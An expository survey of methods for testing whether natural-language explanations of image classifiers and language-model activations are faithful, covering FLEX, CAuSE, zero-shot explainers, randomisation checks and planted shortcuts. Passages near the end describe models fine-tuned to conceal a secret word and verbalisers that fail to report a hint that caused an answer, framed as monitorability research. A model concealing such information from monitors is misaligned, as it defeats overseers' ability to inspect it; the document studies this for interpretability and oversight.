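Two recurrent networks generate the text, as before, but their image input is now the hidden features multiplied by their gradient weights, with negative weights set to zero. For a toy bird with both marks against open sky, the input would be $(3, 0.5, 0)$ for classifier A and $(0.5, 3, 0)$ for B, so the generator could give them different sentences.

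However, most of the training works against this, because the target is a sentence that a person wrote about the bird, and it is the same whichever classifier is used. The generator therefore learns, in effect, to undo the weighting. If it is trained on B's inputs, it learns to turn $(0.5, 3, 0)$ into "a red crown and a black cheek patch", and if it is trained on A's inputs, it learns to turn $(3, 0.5, 0)$ into the same phrase.

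The relevance loss should counteract this by rewarding the generator for giving a high probability to words with a high weight $g(w)$. This weight is the sum of three terms, which apply if the word is in $D_r$, in the human description of the image, and in any description of the class, respectively. Each term equals $-\log(|D'|/|D|)$, where $|D'|$ is the size of the corresponding set and $|D|$ is the size of the whole vocabulary, so being in a smaller set adds more weight.

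Wickramanayake and colleagues illustrate the sets with a cardinal. The classifier's set is "red" and "crown", the description of the image has six words, and the class has eight. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, an assumption made here for the arithmetic, the weights are:

| Word | Used by the classifier | Describes the image | Describes the class | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crown | 6.2 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 16.2 |
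| cheek patch | 0 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 9.9 |
| wing | 0 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

"Crown" correctly gets the highest weight, but "cheek patch" gets over 60% as much, even though it isn't in the classifier's set. A word that named something the classifier used but appeared in no description of the image or class would get 6.2, less than "cheek patch". The loss is therefore weakest when the classifier relies on something people don't mention, which is when an explanation would be most informative. Foliage would be an example, and the word may not even be in the vocabulary, because the CUB descriptions mostly leave out the background.

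### Scoring a sentence against a heatmap

To test whether the sentences match the classifier's reasons, Wickramanayake and colleagues use Grad-CAM, a method that produces a heatmap of the regions behind a prediction. They take the bird part nearest the hottest point and look up the words for it in the human description. Their decision-relevance measure, DREL, is the share of those words that also appear in the generated sentence:

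$$\text{DREL}=\frac{|O_T\cap G_J|}{|O_T|},$$

where $O_T$ is the set of words for the highlighted part and $G_J$ is the set of words in the sentence. They also tested FLEX on photographs of human activities, where the parts are objects such as a bicycle or a cello. Its rivals were the 2016 bird generator and a 2018 system by Park and colleagues, which weights the image features by an attention map.

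| Generator | DREL, birds | DREL, activities |
|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 17.85 | 16.11 |
| FLEX without the relevance loss | 16.48 | 14.13 |
| Hendricks and colleagues (2016) | 15.67 | 13.46 |
| Park and colleagues (2018) | 15.02 | 13.92 |
| Plain describer, without gradients or relevance loss | 13.67 | 13.48 |

FLEX scores highest on both datasets, and the second row suggests that both the gradients and the relevance loss help. But all the scores are low. Even FLEX's sentences leave out more than 80% of the words for the highlighted part, and on the bird dataset FLEX beats the plain describer by only about four points.

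The measure also favours FLEX. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map of the last convolutional layer by its average gradient and adds the results to make a heatmap, and FLEX multiplies its input by the same kind of gradient. If these gradients highlight the wrong part of the bird, FLEX can get a high score for a sentence about that part. The researchers also used the DREL score to choose the strength of the relevance loss, and they report the chosen setting's score, 17.85, in the final comparison. This probably matters less, since FLEX scores better than both rivals on the birds even without that loss.

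DREL has no penalty for extra words, so a sentence that listed every part of the bird would score very well. A better test would be to cover each part in turn and see which one the classification depends on, as the researchers did with the cardinal's crown and cheek patch. Covering parts has its own problems, but it doesn't use the gradients that FLEX relies on.

A second test used photographs that the classifier got wrong. Wickramanayake and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if every feature it named belonged to both the true and the predicted species, and 70.5% of FLEX's explanations met this standard. For example, when the classifier labelled a fox sparrow "sage thrasher", FLEX's sentence mentioned a speckled belly and breast and a short pointy bill, which both species have. However, classifiers tend to confuse species that look alike and share many features, so an explanation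 can pass without naming the features that caused the mistake.

### Generating text without human explanations

These designs share the problem of training on human sentences. Sammani and Deligiannis (2025), in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, argue that this makes explanations reflect what annotators want, and they use no such sentences. They start from the fact that a classifier already links some text to its hidden features. In the last layer, each class has a name, such as "goldfish", and a list of weights $\omega_c$, so ImageNet's 1,000 classes provide 1,000 pairs of a name and a weight vector.

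A text encoder turns "an image of a goldfish" into a list of numbers, and a small network $m$ learns to convert this list into the goldfish weights. Its loss is

$$\sum_c\left(1-\frac{m(t_c)\cdot\omega_c}{\lVert m(t_c)\rVert\,\lVert\omega_c\rVert}\right),$$

where $t_c$ is the encoded text for class $c$. Training takes about ten seconds. Any other text, such as "a freshwater fish", can then go through the same two steps, and its similarity to an image is the cosine between the resulting vector and $h(x)$.

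Sammani and Deligiannis generate sentences with GPT-2, a small language model whose weights they keep fixed. They steer its output with a few adjustable vectors, called a prefix. At each position, they take GPT-2's 512 most likely next words, map the sentence so far plus each candidate into the classifier's feature space, and adjust the prefix to favour the candidates closest to $h(x)$. Another loss term keeps the text fluent. They repeat the process 20 times and keep the sentence that CLIP scores as the best match for the image. When a classifier labelled a photograph of a leatherback turtle "volcano", the generated sentence mentioned lava and "a bright red glow", which suggests that the photograph's colour caused the mistake.

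The reliability of such a sentence depends partly on the mapping from text to features, which is trained only on class names. In one test, the researchers trained the mapping on 900 classes and applied it to the names of the other 100. A ResNet-50 choosing among all 1,000 classes then correctly labelled 33% of the images from those 100 classes. That is far better than chance, but phrases such as "red glow" are even less like the training names, so the mapping is probably less reliable for them. For another network, the top concept for a photograph of a tench, a fish, was "10 legs". Sammani and Deligiannis think the network confuses the fins with legs because it divides the image into patches, but an error in the mapping seems at least as likely.

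The sentence also has to resemble all of $h(x)$, including features that contribute nothing to the predicted class. In one failure, the label was "pill bottle" but the text described glass jars, caffeine and garlic powder, apparently because there were jars in the background. If foliage had a weight of zero in the toy classifier, it would still be part of $h(x)$, so a sentence about leaves would still be a good match.

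The evaluation doesn't settle whether the sentences are faithful to the classifier. The method had a CLIP score of 30.56 for a ResNet-50, compared with about 28.5 for four generators trained on human explanations, but the researchers had already used CLIP's score to choose the best of 20 sentences. They also had an image generator draw a picture from each sentence and compared the classifier's features for the drawing and the original. On this measure, the only one that involves the classifier being explained, the method scored 0.708 for the ResNet-50, while the trained generators scored between 0.703 and 0.710. For DINOv2, a transformer, the method scored 0.314, while the trained generators all scored at least 0.354. Even this measure doesn't use the classifier's last layer, so it would give classifiers A and B the same score for the same sentence.

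Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, also object to matching text with the whole image. In their example, an earlier method of this kind explained the label "cat" with the word "cushions". Their method finds the six units that contribute most to the logit, synthesises an image that strongly activates them, then uses CLIP to find phrases that match the synthetic image's features. For the cat, it returned "whisker spots".

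*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, by the same three researchers, tested both methods by nudging the hidden features towards the top phrase. For a ResNet-50, the logit fell in 25% of cases with the synthetic images and 39% with whole-image matching. For one transformer, it fell more often with the synthetic images, in 63% of cases compared with 49%. The researchers' newer method chooses phrases by this same nudge, so its lower rate of 4% on the ResNet-50 is to be expected. The nudge uses the last layer, so the method could distinguish A from B. But a phrase can raise the logit without being true of the photograph, and the candidates include general descriptions of the class. The top phrase could therefore be "red crown" when the crown is out of the frame.

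### CAuSE: a copied classifier and swapped neurons

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) keeps the human explanations but adds a stronger link to the classifier. It works with classifiers that take a picture and a text together, for example to decide whether a meme is offensive. The classifier has a frozen encoder $E$, which turns the input $z$ into a representation $E(z)$, and a frozen final part $C_1$, which turns the representation into class probabilities.

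The explainer is a chain of four trainable parts:

1. A small network converts $E(z)$ into a form that GPT-2 can read as its first word.
2. GPT-2 produces the explanation.
3. An aggregator adds up GPT-2's scores for every word in its vocabulary over all positions in the sentence, and converts the totals into a vector of the same size as $E(z)$.
4. A copy of the classifier's final part, $C_2$, reads this vector and predicts the class.

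Once training is over, only the first two parts are needed to produce text.

The training loss is the sum of four terms:

$$L=L_\phi+L_{TS}+L_{IIT}+R_{\text{match}}.$$

$L_\phi$ is the usual language-model loss on written explanations. People wrote the explanations for two of the three datasets. GPT-4o wrote those for the memes, and people corrected some of them. $L_{TS}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the class probabilities of $C_1$ and $C_2$, so it penalizes the copy for predicting differently from the original. $R_{\text{match}}$ measures the difference between the weights of $C_1$ and $C_2$.

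$L_{IIT}$ compares $C_1$ and $C_2$ under an interchange intervention. The researchers run one input, the base, through both and record the value of the neuron at the same place in each. They then run a second input, the source, but overwrite that neuron in each with its own recorded value. The loss is the divergence between the resulting probabilities. Each training step swaps a random 20% of the neurons.

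Swapping a neuron's value can reveal a difference between the toy classifiers that $L_{TS}$ misses. Suppose a copy meant to imitate A has B's weights. A and the copy both give a probability of 0.73 for a bird with both marks against open sky, so $L_{TS}$ is zero. If this bird is the source and a bird with only the cheek patch is the base, overwriting the source's crown feature with the base's value of 0 lowers A's probability to 0.12 but the copy's only to 0.62. The divergence is then about 0.55, and training would push the copy towards A's weights. The swap needs no unusual images, such as photographs of birds without crowns, as long as the data contain two values of the neuron to swap.

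Bandyopadhyay and colleagues give a worked example with three classes. On the base input, $C_1$ returns probabilities of 0.10, 0.82 and 0.08 and $C_2$ returns 0.20, 0.65 and 0.15, for an $L_{TS}$ of 0.0307. The chosen neuron has a value of 0.67 in $C_1$ and 0.37 in $C_2$. With these values swapped into the source run, the probabilities are 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20 for $C_1$ and 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 for $C_2$, and $L_{IIT}$ is 0.0361. (Both figures use logarithms to base 10. With natural logarithms they would be 0.0709 and 0.0833.)

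The researchers test the explainer by finding a small change to $E(z)$ that makes the frozen classifier switch to another class, then checking whether the explainer switches to the same class. They measure agreement with an F1 score. Sometimes the altered input produces text that doesn't name any class, so they also record the share of usable texts and report the harmonic mean of the two figures. The table gives this mean for three versions of the training, in the order text loss only / with $L_{TS}$ / all four terms.

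| Classifier | Is the meme offensive? | Does the picture support a statement? | Answering a question about a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP+MFB | 18.2 / 10.5 / 52.7 | 42.9 / 41.3 / 76.2 | 59.1 / 58.8 / 60.4 |
| VisualBERT | 38.9 / 40.7 / 51.5 | 59.2 / 68.9 / 63.8 | 11.4 / 9.9 / 40.2 |
| FLAVA | 4.5 / 45.2 / 25.1 | 63.2 / 67.6 / 68.5 | 41.5 / 29.0 / 44.9 |
| Qwen-VL | 55.4 / 65.6 / 66.0 | 77.9 / 69.6 / 80.8 | 18.3 / 8.3 / 28.7 |

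The full loss gives the best result in 10 of the 12 cases, sometimes by a wide margin. The figure of 42.9 looks like an error, since its two components give 29.0, which would make the improvement larger. Some of the gain comes from producing usable text more often. For CLIP+MFB on memes, the share of usable texts rose from 10% to 50%, while agreement among them fell from 83% to 55%. With two classes, 55% is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing, although an explainer that ignored the change would do much worse. All the results come from one random seed, so small differences such as 65.6 against 66.0 mean little.

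### Does the guarantee reach the sentence?

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues argue that the explainer becomes a causal abstraction of the classifier, which means that matching interventions on the two have matching effects. A key step is a lemma that the first three parts of the chain, from $E(z)$ through GPT-2 to the aggregator's output, return $E(z)$ unchanged. They prove this only for an idealised case with two neurons. If it holds in general, the copy receives the same input as the original. Because it also has the same weights, it would respond to interventions in the same way whatever words GPT-2 produced, just as classifier A's formula still held when rewritten in terms of "pizza", "violin" and "Tuesday".

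The words can be irrelevant partly because the copy receives totals of GPT-2's scores for the entire vocabulary, about 50,000 numbers, instead of the words themselves. Suppose that at some position "red" scores 5.0 and "black" 4.9 for one image, and 5.0 and 0.1 for another. If GPT-2 picks the highest-scoring word, the user reads "red" both times, but the copy receives different numbers. The aggregator could rebuild much of $E(z)$ from the scores of words that don't appear in the sentence.

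Only one of the four terms in the loss, $L_\phi$, deals directly with the wording, and it rewards similarity to the written explanations. The other three evidently change the wording through GPT-2's scores, because the full method produces different sentences from the simpler versions. But none of these terms requires the reason named in a sentence to be the actual reason for the classifier's decision.

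The main test has a similar gap because it compares classes, not reasons. The explanations usually state the label, as in "offensive because it promotes harmful stereotypes", so an explainer could pass by changing "offensive" to "not offensive" and attaching any reason. It is also unclear how much the test depends on the generated text. The paper describes the explainer's class as coming from that text, but the pseudocode takes it from $C_2$.

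A stricter design would let the copy read only the finished sentence, with the label removed. The text classifier in the 2016 bird generator already read only sampled words, but its target was the true species. That target would have to be replaced with the fixed classifier's output, including its mistakes. The stated reasons would then have to contain enough information to predict that output, though they could still differ from the classifier's own reasons.

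One of CAuSE's evaluations tests the reasons given in the explanations. It uses LIME, which estimates how much each word and image region affected a prediction, and a multimodal language model, which ranks three explanations by how well they fit the prediction and LIME's results. On a scale from 0 to 2, the full method averaged between 1.01 and 1.15 on the three datasets, and the version with only the text loss averaged between 0.87 and 0.98. This is some evidence that the extra loss terms improve the reasons, but the gap is modest and the result depends on both LIME and the language model's judgment.

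The sentences also became less like the human explanations on many of the tasks. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues interpret this as a consequence of faithfulness, since a classifier may not reason as people do. But some of the explanations are wrong about the picture, such as one that described a photograph of a juggler as a man running along a track and jumping over a hurdle. A lower similarity score doesn't show whether an explanation accurately reflects a strange reason or describes the picture badly.

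Their best example is a classifier that answered "yes" when asked whether a photograph showed a storm. The version trained only on human text mentioned the sky above the clouds. The full method produced "yes because it is black and white", which the researchers see as a sign that the classifier relies on a shortcut. They may be right, and the explanation is easy to test by showing the classifier a colour version of the same photograph.

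## Testing whether the explanation depends on the classifier

One can test an explanation by changing the input, such as by showing the classifier a colour photograph in black and white, or by keeping the input and changing or withholding the classifier. If classifiers A and B label a bird for different reasons and an explainer writes the same "because" sentence for both, the sentence can't be accurate for both. If the sentence changes with the classifier, it must depend on something in the classifier, but that may not be the reason for the label.

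How to interpret the result also depends on whether the engineer keeps the explanation head or retrains it for the new classifier. If the engineer keeps it, the head may return different concepts only because it wasn't trained on the new classifier's features. Retraining adapts the head to those features but can hide a real difference between the classifiers, as when FLEX's text generator learns to turn classifier B's weighted features into the same human description as classifier A's.

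### Withholding the classifier

The simplest control is an explainer that receives only the input. For a bird classifier, an engineer could train a separate image network on the head's concept labels and compare its score with the head's. If the separate network does equally well, the head's score is no evidence about the classifier.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran this control on language models in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They studied verbalisers, which are language models that take in the hidden features of another model, the target, and put them into words. They asked whether the words contain anything a reader couldn't get from the target's input.

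They tested two methods, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Patchscopes needs no training and inserts the features of a single token (a word or part of a word) into a language model that is completing a prompt. LIT trains the verbaliser to answer questions about the features of all the tokens at one layer. The test questions came from earlier papers on these methods and asked for facts such as the currency of the United States. The baseline was the same language model without access to the features. It received the target's input and the question as ordinary text.

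| Method | What it receives | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LIT (trained) | features of all tokens | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes (untrained) | features of one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Each score is the share of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of question. The baseline does well because the verbaliser and the target are copies of one model, so a verbaliser given "United States" can supply "dollar" from its own weights. Patchscopes does worst, even though it produces an answer for every layer that receives the features and only one of those answers has to be correct.

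LIT and the baseline tie on these questions, so the questions can't show whether LIT uses information from the target.

### Rebuilding the input from the features

A verbaliser that never receives the text might still recover it from the features and then answer from memory. To test whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained an inversion model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the original text from layer-15 features. An ordinary copy of Llama 3 then answered the test questions using only the reconstructed text.

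With the features of every token, the answers were correct 64% of the time on average, the same as LIT. With the features of only one token, the reconstructions were less accurate and the best average was about 30%, compared with 38% for Patchscopes. The features therefore contain enough of the input to account for LIT's score, but the experiment doesn't show that LIT works this way. A bird head that looks up attributes by species works similarly.

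Later researchers call this problem text inversion and try to write questions that avoid it. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) study activation oracles, which are verbalisers trained to answer many kinds of question about hidden features. They had a language model split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second half that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. In a separate test, an oracle had to explain why the target was about to change course in its reasoning. The oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 when given the features of the last 50 tokens, better than the target itself scored from the full text, and 1.26 when given only the last token's features.

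An input-only baseline can also be too weak. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a verbaliser trained to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the features. They asked a language model, Qwen3-8B, to identify a writer's age group, native language or historical period. It did better with descriptions of its own features than with the document under almost all of 32 wordings of the question. But a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, was much more accurate with the document alone. So the descriptions revealed information that Qwen3-8B couldn't report when asked, but that information was also in the text.

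Denamganaï (2026) proves a general limit of this kind in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. The features can't contain more information than the text about any fact the text settles, and the description can't contain more than the features. A good enough reader of the text will therefore match or beat any verbaliser on questions about such facts. Comparing the two is more informative for questions about the model, such as why it gave an answer.

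In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built such a comparison from behaviour they found in ordinary conversations. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". For each case, another language model predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour, once from the transcript alone and once with a tool that reads the target model's features.

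None of the three tools tested, including an activation oracle and a verbaliser of the kind Bazzani and Mossing studied, improved the predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but the verbaliser's descriptions stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. A parallel head's explanations can similarly mention a feature and the predicted class without identifying whether the feature caused the prediction.

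### Random weights

Another test replaces the classifier's learned weights with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to study heatmaps of influential pixels. They randomised an image classifier progressively from the last layer to the first and recomputed the heatmaps at each stage. In a separate experiment, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in the others.

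The heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed even when the whole network was random. They looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without using a classifier. The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. With integrated gradients, the shape of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, although the signs of the pixel scores no longer agreed with the original ones. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that looking at heatmaps is a poor way to judge them.

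Applied to a parallel head, the test gives different results depending on what the engineer randomises and whether the head is retrained.

| Randomised part | Head | Likely output | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | kept | exactly the same concepts | the head doesn't depend on the last layer |
| Whole classifier | kept | mostly arbitrary concepts | the head reads $h(x)$, which its design already guarantees |
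| Whole classifier | retrained | possibly still fairly accurate | some of the accuracy doesn't depend on what the classifier learned |

The middle row is the easiest to misread. Randomising everything would turn the sentences into nonsense for any head that takes $h(x)$ as input, including one that outputs only concepts with a weight of zero. The nonsense therefore doesn't show that the original sentences were faithful.

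Retraining the head on a random network gives a more useful comparison, because random networks preserve much of their input. Hermann and Lampinen could read colour, shape and texture from untrained networks. If the retrained head still described crowns well, its accuracy would be poor evidence that the trained classifier had learned anything about crowns. A large drop in accuracy would show that training made crowns easier to read from the network, but not that the last layer uses them.

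### Why a bigger change isn't a better explanation

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking explanation methods by how much their heatmaps change when the network is randomised. They started from two tests that disagreed about Guided Backpropagation. It did badly in the randomisation test, but when they blurred the regions that each method marked as important, its regions mattered more to the prediction than those of several gradient methods.

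A method that returned random dots would appear highly sensitive to the classifier. The usual measure of similarity between two heatmaps depends on how their pixels vary together, and Binder and colleagues prove that uncorrelated noise brings the expected similarity close to its minimum. Text generators that sample their words have a similar problem, so before counting a changed sentence as a pass, an engineer should check how much the sentence changes between two runs on the same classifier.

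The other problem is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's activity intact. The lower layers still respond more strongly to some parts of the image than to others, and the strong responses tend to make the largest contributions even when the weights that follow are random. Suppose the crown feature has a value of 10 and the cheek-patch feature a value of 1, and the engineer draws new weights for both from the same bell curve centred on zero. The crown will then make the larger contribution, ignoring signs, in about 94% of draws. A faithful explanation that ranks concepts by the size of their contributions should therefore usually put the crown first both before and after randomisation.

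ResNets have skip connections, which copy features past a layer, so even the output can stay similar when one layer is randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the end of a ResNet-34, the new logits were still clearly correlated with the old ones, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too.

They accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, but recommend using the test only to check whether it changes at all. This check works well for explanation heads because a parallel head's scores stay exactly the same when the last layer changes. Activity that survives the change can't justify that result if the head is supposed to explain the label.

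A pass also applies only to a particular pairing of method and model. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, rated how much heatmaps changed when they randomised three networks that locate objects in pictures. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, scored 7 on one network, 5 on another and 1 on the third. It differs from a plain gradient only at a certain kind of unit, and the network on which it scored 7 has no such units. (The ratings are subjective and cover 15 images.)

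### Shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images whose labels they had randomly shuffled. Such a network can only memorise its training images. Their networks classified more than 95% of the training images correctly but did no better than guessing on new ones. They argue that if an explanation stays the same when a network is trained on CT scans with randomly reassigned diagnoses, it can't have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

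For handwritten digits, plain gradients changed substantially, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence. A viewer could easily have mistaken that result for a sensible explanation.

In this test, the engineer trains the classifier on shuffled species names but keeps the head's concept labels correct. They then have to retrain the head, because the new classifier's features may have nothing in common with the old ones. A control task instead gives the head random labels and leaves the classifier unchanged.

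If the retrained head still outputs "this is a cardinal because it has a red crown" when the new classifier predicts "cardinal", the connection between red crowns and cardinals came from the head's own training or its template, because the new classifier was trained on random labels and could not have learned it. If the head gets worse instead, the result is harder to interpret. Memorising random labels may damage the features that describe crowns, which would make a parallel head worse even if it had never depended on the classifier's reasons.

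### Swapping in a model with different reasons or knowledge

Random weights and shuffled labels both produce unusable classifiers. A more realistic test compares two working classifiers that give the same label for different reasons, as A and B do for a bird with both marks. The labels must agree because a generator that receives the label can change its sentence in response to the label alone.

With A and B, a parallel head that is kept fails this test, and a head that reports concept contributions passes. The explanation must also change in the right direction, since one that switched from "red crown" to "yellow belly" would change with the classifier but still be wrong about B.

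Li and colleagues ran a version of this test on knowledge instead of reasons. They trained target models on invented biographies that gave each person a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and used verbalisers that had not been trained on these biographies. A correct answer should then have to come from the target's features.

In one dataset the attributes matched the apparent origin of each person's name, and LIT named the right country for 72% of people. When the researchers shuffled the attributes between people, its accuracy fell to 3%. With fantasy names and attributes, LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on all six attributes, although the target model had learned them. The verbalisers had apparently been guessing from the names. When they received features from the model trained on shuffled facts, their answers fitted the unshuffled facts better than the shuffled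 ones.

The researchers then trained the verbaliser on the fantasy biographies too. Averaged over the attributes, LIT got 24% right and Patchscopes 35%. They also tested a target that had no information about the fantasy people. A faithful verbaliser should have had nothing to report, but LIT got 27% right and Patchscopes 37%. Whether the target had this information seems to have made little difference. However, each attribute had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes gets many attempts, so guesses account for part of all four figures.

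### Newer verbalisers

Li and colleagues suggest that a verbaliser may have to learn from the same data as its target, but *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) shows that this isn't always necessary. The paper tested oracles on targets fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracles had received no features from any fine-tuned model during training, yet they found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model.

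Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, did a proper swap, changing the model while keeping the verbaliser the same. They fine-tuned copies of one language model to each conceal a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"), then gave the copies identical prompts that contained none of these words. On text that was identical across the copies, the verbaliser named a copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the models.

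This is strong evidence that a verbaliser can report something about its target beyond the input, but it may be an easy case. A model trained to hint at "moon" probably represents that word internally throughout its replies, whereas a fictional person's favourite food matters only when someone asks about it. The tools that Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested on ordinary behaviour had also done well earlier on fine-tuned models.

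An explainer can also do poorly after a swap because another model's features are hard to read. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) retrained the explainer for every pairing and scored how well its descriptions predicted where in a text a feature would be active. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 out of 100 when explaining its own full features, while Qwen3-8B scored 21.1 on the same features. Torrielli and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty because each copy was close to the model the verbaliser was trained on.

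### What carries over to classifier heads

The input-only baseline also applies directly to explanation heads. So does the warning about knowledge in the explainer, most clearly for heads that contain a language model. If a classifier labels a photograph "volcano", GPT-2 can write about lava whether or not anything resembling lava affected the label.

A linear probe has no such general knowledge, only what it learns from its concept labels. With species-level labels, such as those for the CUB birds, it still learns which attributes usually go together.

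The numerical results on fictional people don't carry over to explanation heads. They concern facts that a target has stored, whereas an explanation head is supposed to report which features produced a label. A verbaliser could pass every knowledge test and still give a wrong reason. The classifier case is simpler in one respect, because a verbaliser's design doesn't show how much it relies on its own memory, while a parallel head's design is enough to show that it ignores the last layer.

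For verbalisers, Li and colleagues propose collecting inputs to which the verbaliser and the target would give different answers, then checking whether the verbaliser changes its answer once it receives the target's features. An engineer could test a text head in a similar way by choosing photographs for which the head's language model would predict the wrong evidence from the label alone.

### Inputs the classifier gets wrong

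When a classifier makes a mistake, the evidence for the true class differs from the evidence for the predicted class. Testing on these mistakes takes the least work of all the tests because the engineer uses the same classifier and head.

Suppose classifier A is given a photograph of a woodpecker with a red crown and a barred back against open sky. Its score is $3 - 2.5 = 0.5$, so it labels the bird "cardinal" with a probability of 0.62. A head trained to describe birds would mention both features, but the barred back is evidence for a woodpecker, and A has no weight for it. If a head often gives evidence for the true class as the reason for a wrong label, it is describing the photograph rather than explaining the classifier's decision.

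Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020), in *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation*, tested an explainer for music classifiers this way. Their classifier had to tell guitars from pianos but had learned to listen for drums. On clips that combined pianos with drums and guitars with none, its accuracy was only 13%. The explainer, audioLIME, splits a clip into instruments, removes them in different combinations and runs the classifier on each result. For pianos that the classifier had mistaken for guitars, audioLIME ranked the drums as the most important instrument more than 99% of the time. A describer would have had no reason to prefer the drums to the piano. (The researchers also ran audioLIME on ten untrained networks, and the systematic preference disappeared.)

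A head that receives the predicted label can pass this test even if its explanation does not depend on how the classifier reached that prediction. For example, the bird generator of Hendricks and colleagues described a cliff swallow as having the colours of a painted bunting because the researchers had given the generator the label "painted bunting". Requiring the evidence to be visible in the photograph would rule out that description, but it would still allow one that listed features common to both species, even if the classifier had not used them.

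A harder version compares mistakes that look the same but have different causes. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the correct option, followed by a last question with the mark beside a wrong one. Some of its wrong answers came from following the mark, since it answered correctly when they removed it. On other questions it gave the same wrong answer with or without the mark. They collected 438 questions of each type and tested whether the two types could be distinguished from descriptions of the features. Unlike on most of their other tests, results didn't improve when they trained the verbaliser for longer or gave it features from more layers. They suggest that the features may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

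Denamganaï found otherwise in a similar experiment on two other models. A linear probe trained on the features could detect whether a hint had caused the answer, but the verbalisers' descriptions never mentioned the hint. Their training had not rewarded them for reporting it. The corresponding training target for a bird head would be whether removing the crown from the photograph changes the label, instead of whether the photograph shows a crown.

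## Tests with a known answer: planted shortcuts and edited inputs

Researchers usually can't check whether an explanation of a classifier's label is correct, because they don't know why the classifier chose that label. They can create a case where they do know by planting a shortcut in the training data, so that the trained classifier relies on a cue they picked. With any classifier, they can also edit an input so that only one concept changes and record how the output changes.

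### How to plant a shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, set out the design in detail. (Adebayo also led the earlier study of heatmaps under random weights.) One of their tasks was to estimate a child's stage of growth from an X-ray of the hand. The procedure has five steps:

1. Add an irrelevant cue to the training images of one class. The researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.
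2. Train one classifier on the altered images and another without the planted cue.
3. Check that the first classifier learned the cue. Take images that have no tag and that it doesn't label "pre-puberty", add the tag, and count how many change to "pre-puberty". This share is the spurious score, and the classifier counts as spurious if it is above 0.85.
4. Check that the second classifier ignores the cue. It counts as normal if its spurious score is below 0.1 for every class and every cue in the study.
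5. Explain both classifiers' labels on the same tagged images. The explanation should name the tag for the spurious classifier but not for the normal one.

Tests of explanation heads need the normal classifier. A parallel head that can recognise tags reports any visible tag, so it would score perfectly on the spurious classifier. But it would also report the tag for the normal classifier, which shows that it is only describing the image.

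Heatmaps had a similar problem. The correct heatmap for the spurious classifier marks only the tag, and the plain gradient's heatmaps for that classifier had an average similarity of 0.65 to it, where 1 means identical. For the normal classifier, which didn't use the tag, the similarity to this tag-only heatmap was still 0.56.

### Do explanations help people find the shortcut?

The best-known experiment of this kind, from the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, used a classifier trained on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning were then shown ten of its predictions. Two were wrong, a husky on snow classified as a wolf and a wolf without snow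 classified as a husky.

Before seeing any explanations, 12 of the 27 students mentioned snow as something the classifier might use. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlight the parts of a picture that support the label, 25 did. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. These changes are large, but the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. It also had no normal classifier, so it can't show whether such explanations would make people suspect snow when the classifier didn't rely on it.

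Adebayo and colleagues were more interested in users who don't know what to look for. Their three measures cover different situations:

- **Known signal:** On images with the cue, does the explanation of the spurious classifier match the correct answer?
- **Cause for concern:** On images without the cue, how similar are the explanations of the spurious and normal classifiers? If they are very similar, nothing would alert a user who had only ordinary images.
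- **False alarm:** On images with the cue, how similar is the explanation of the normal classifier to that of the spurious one?

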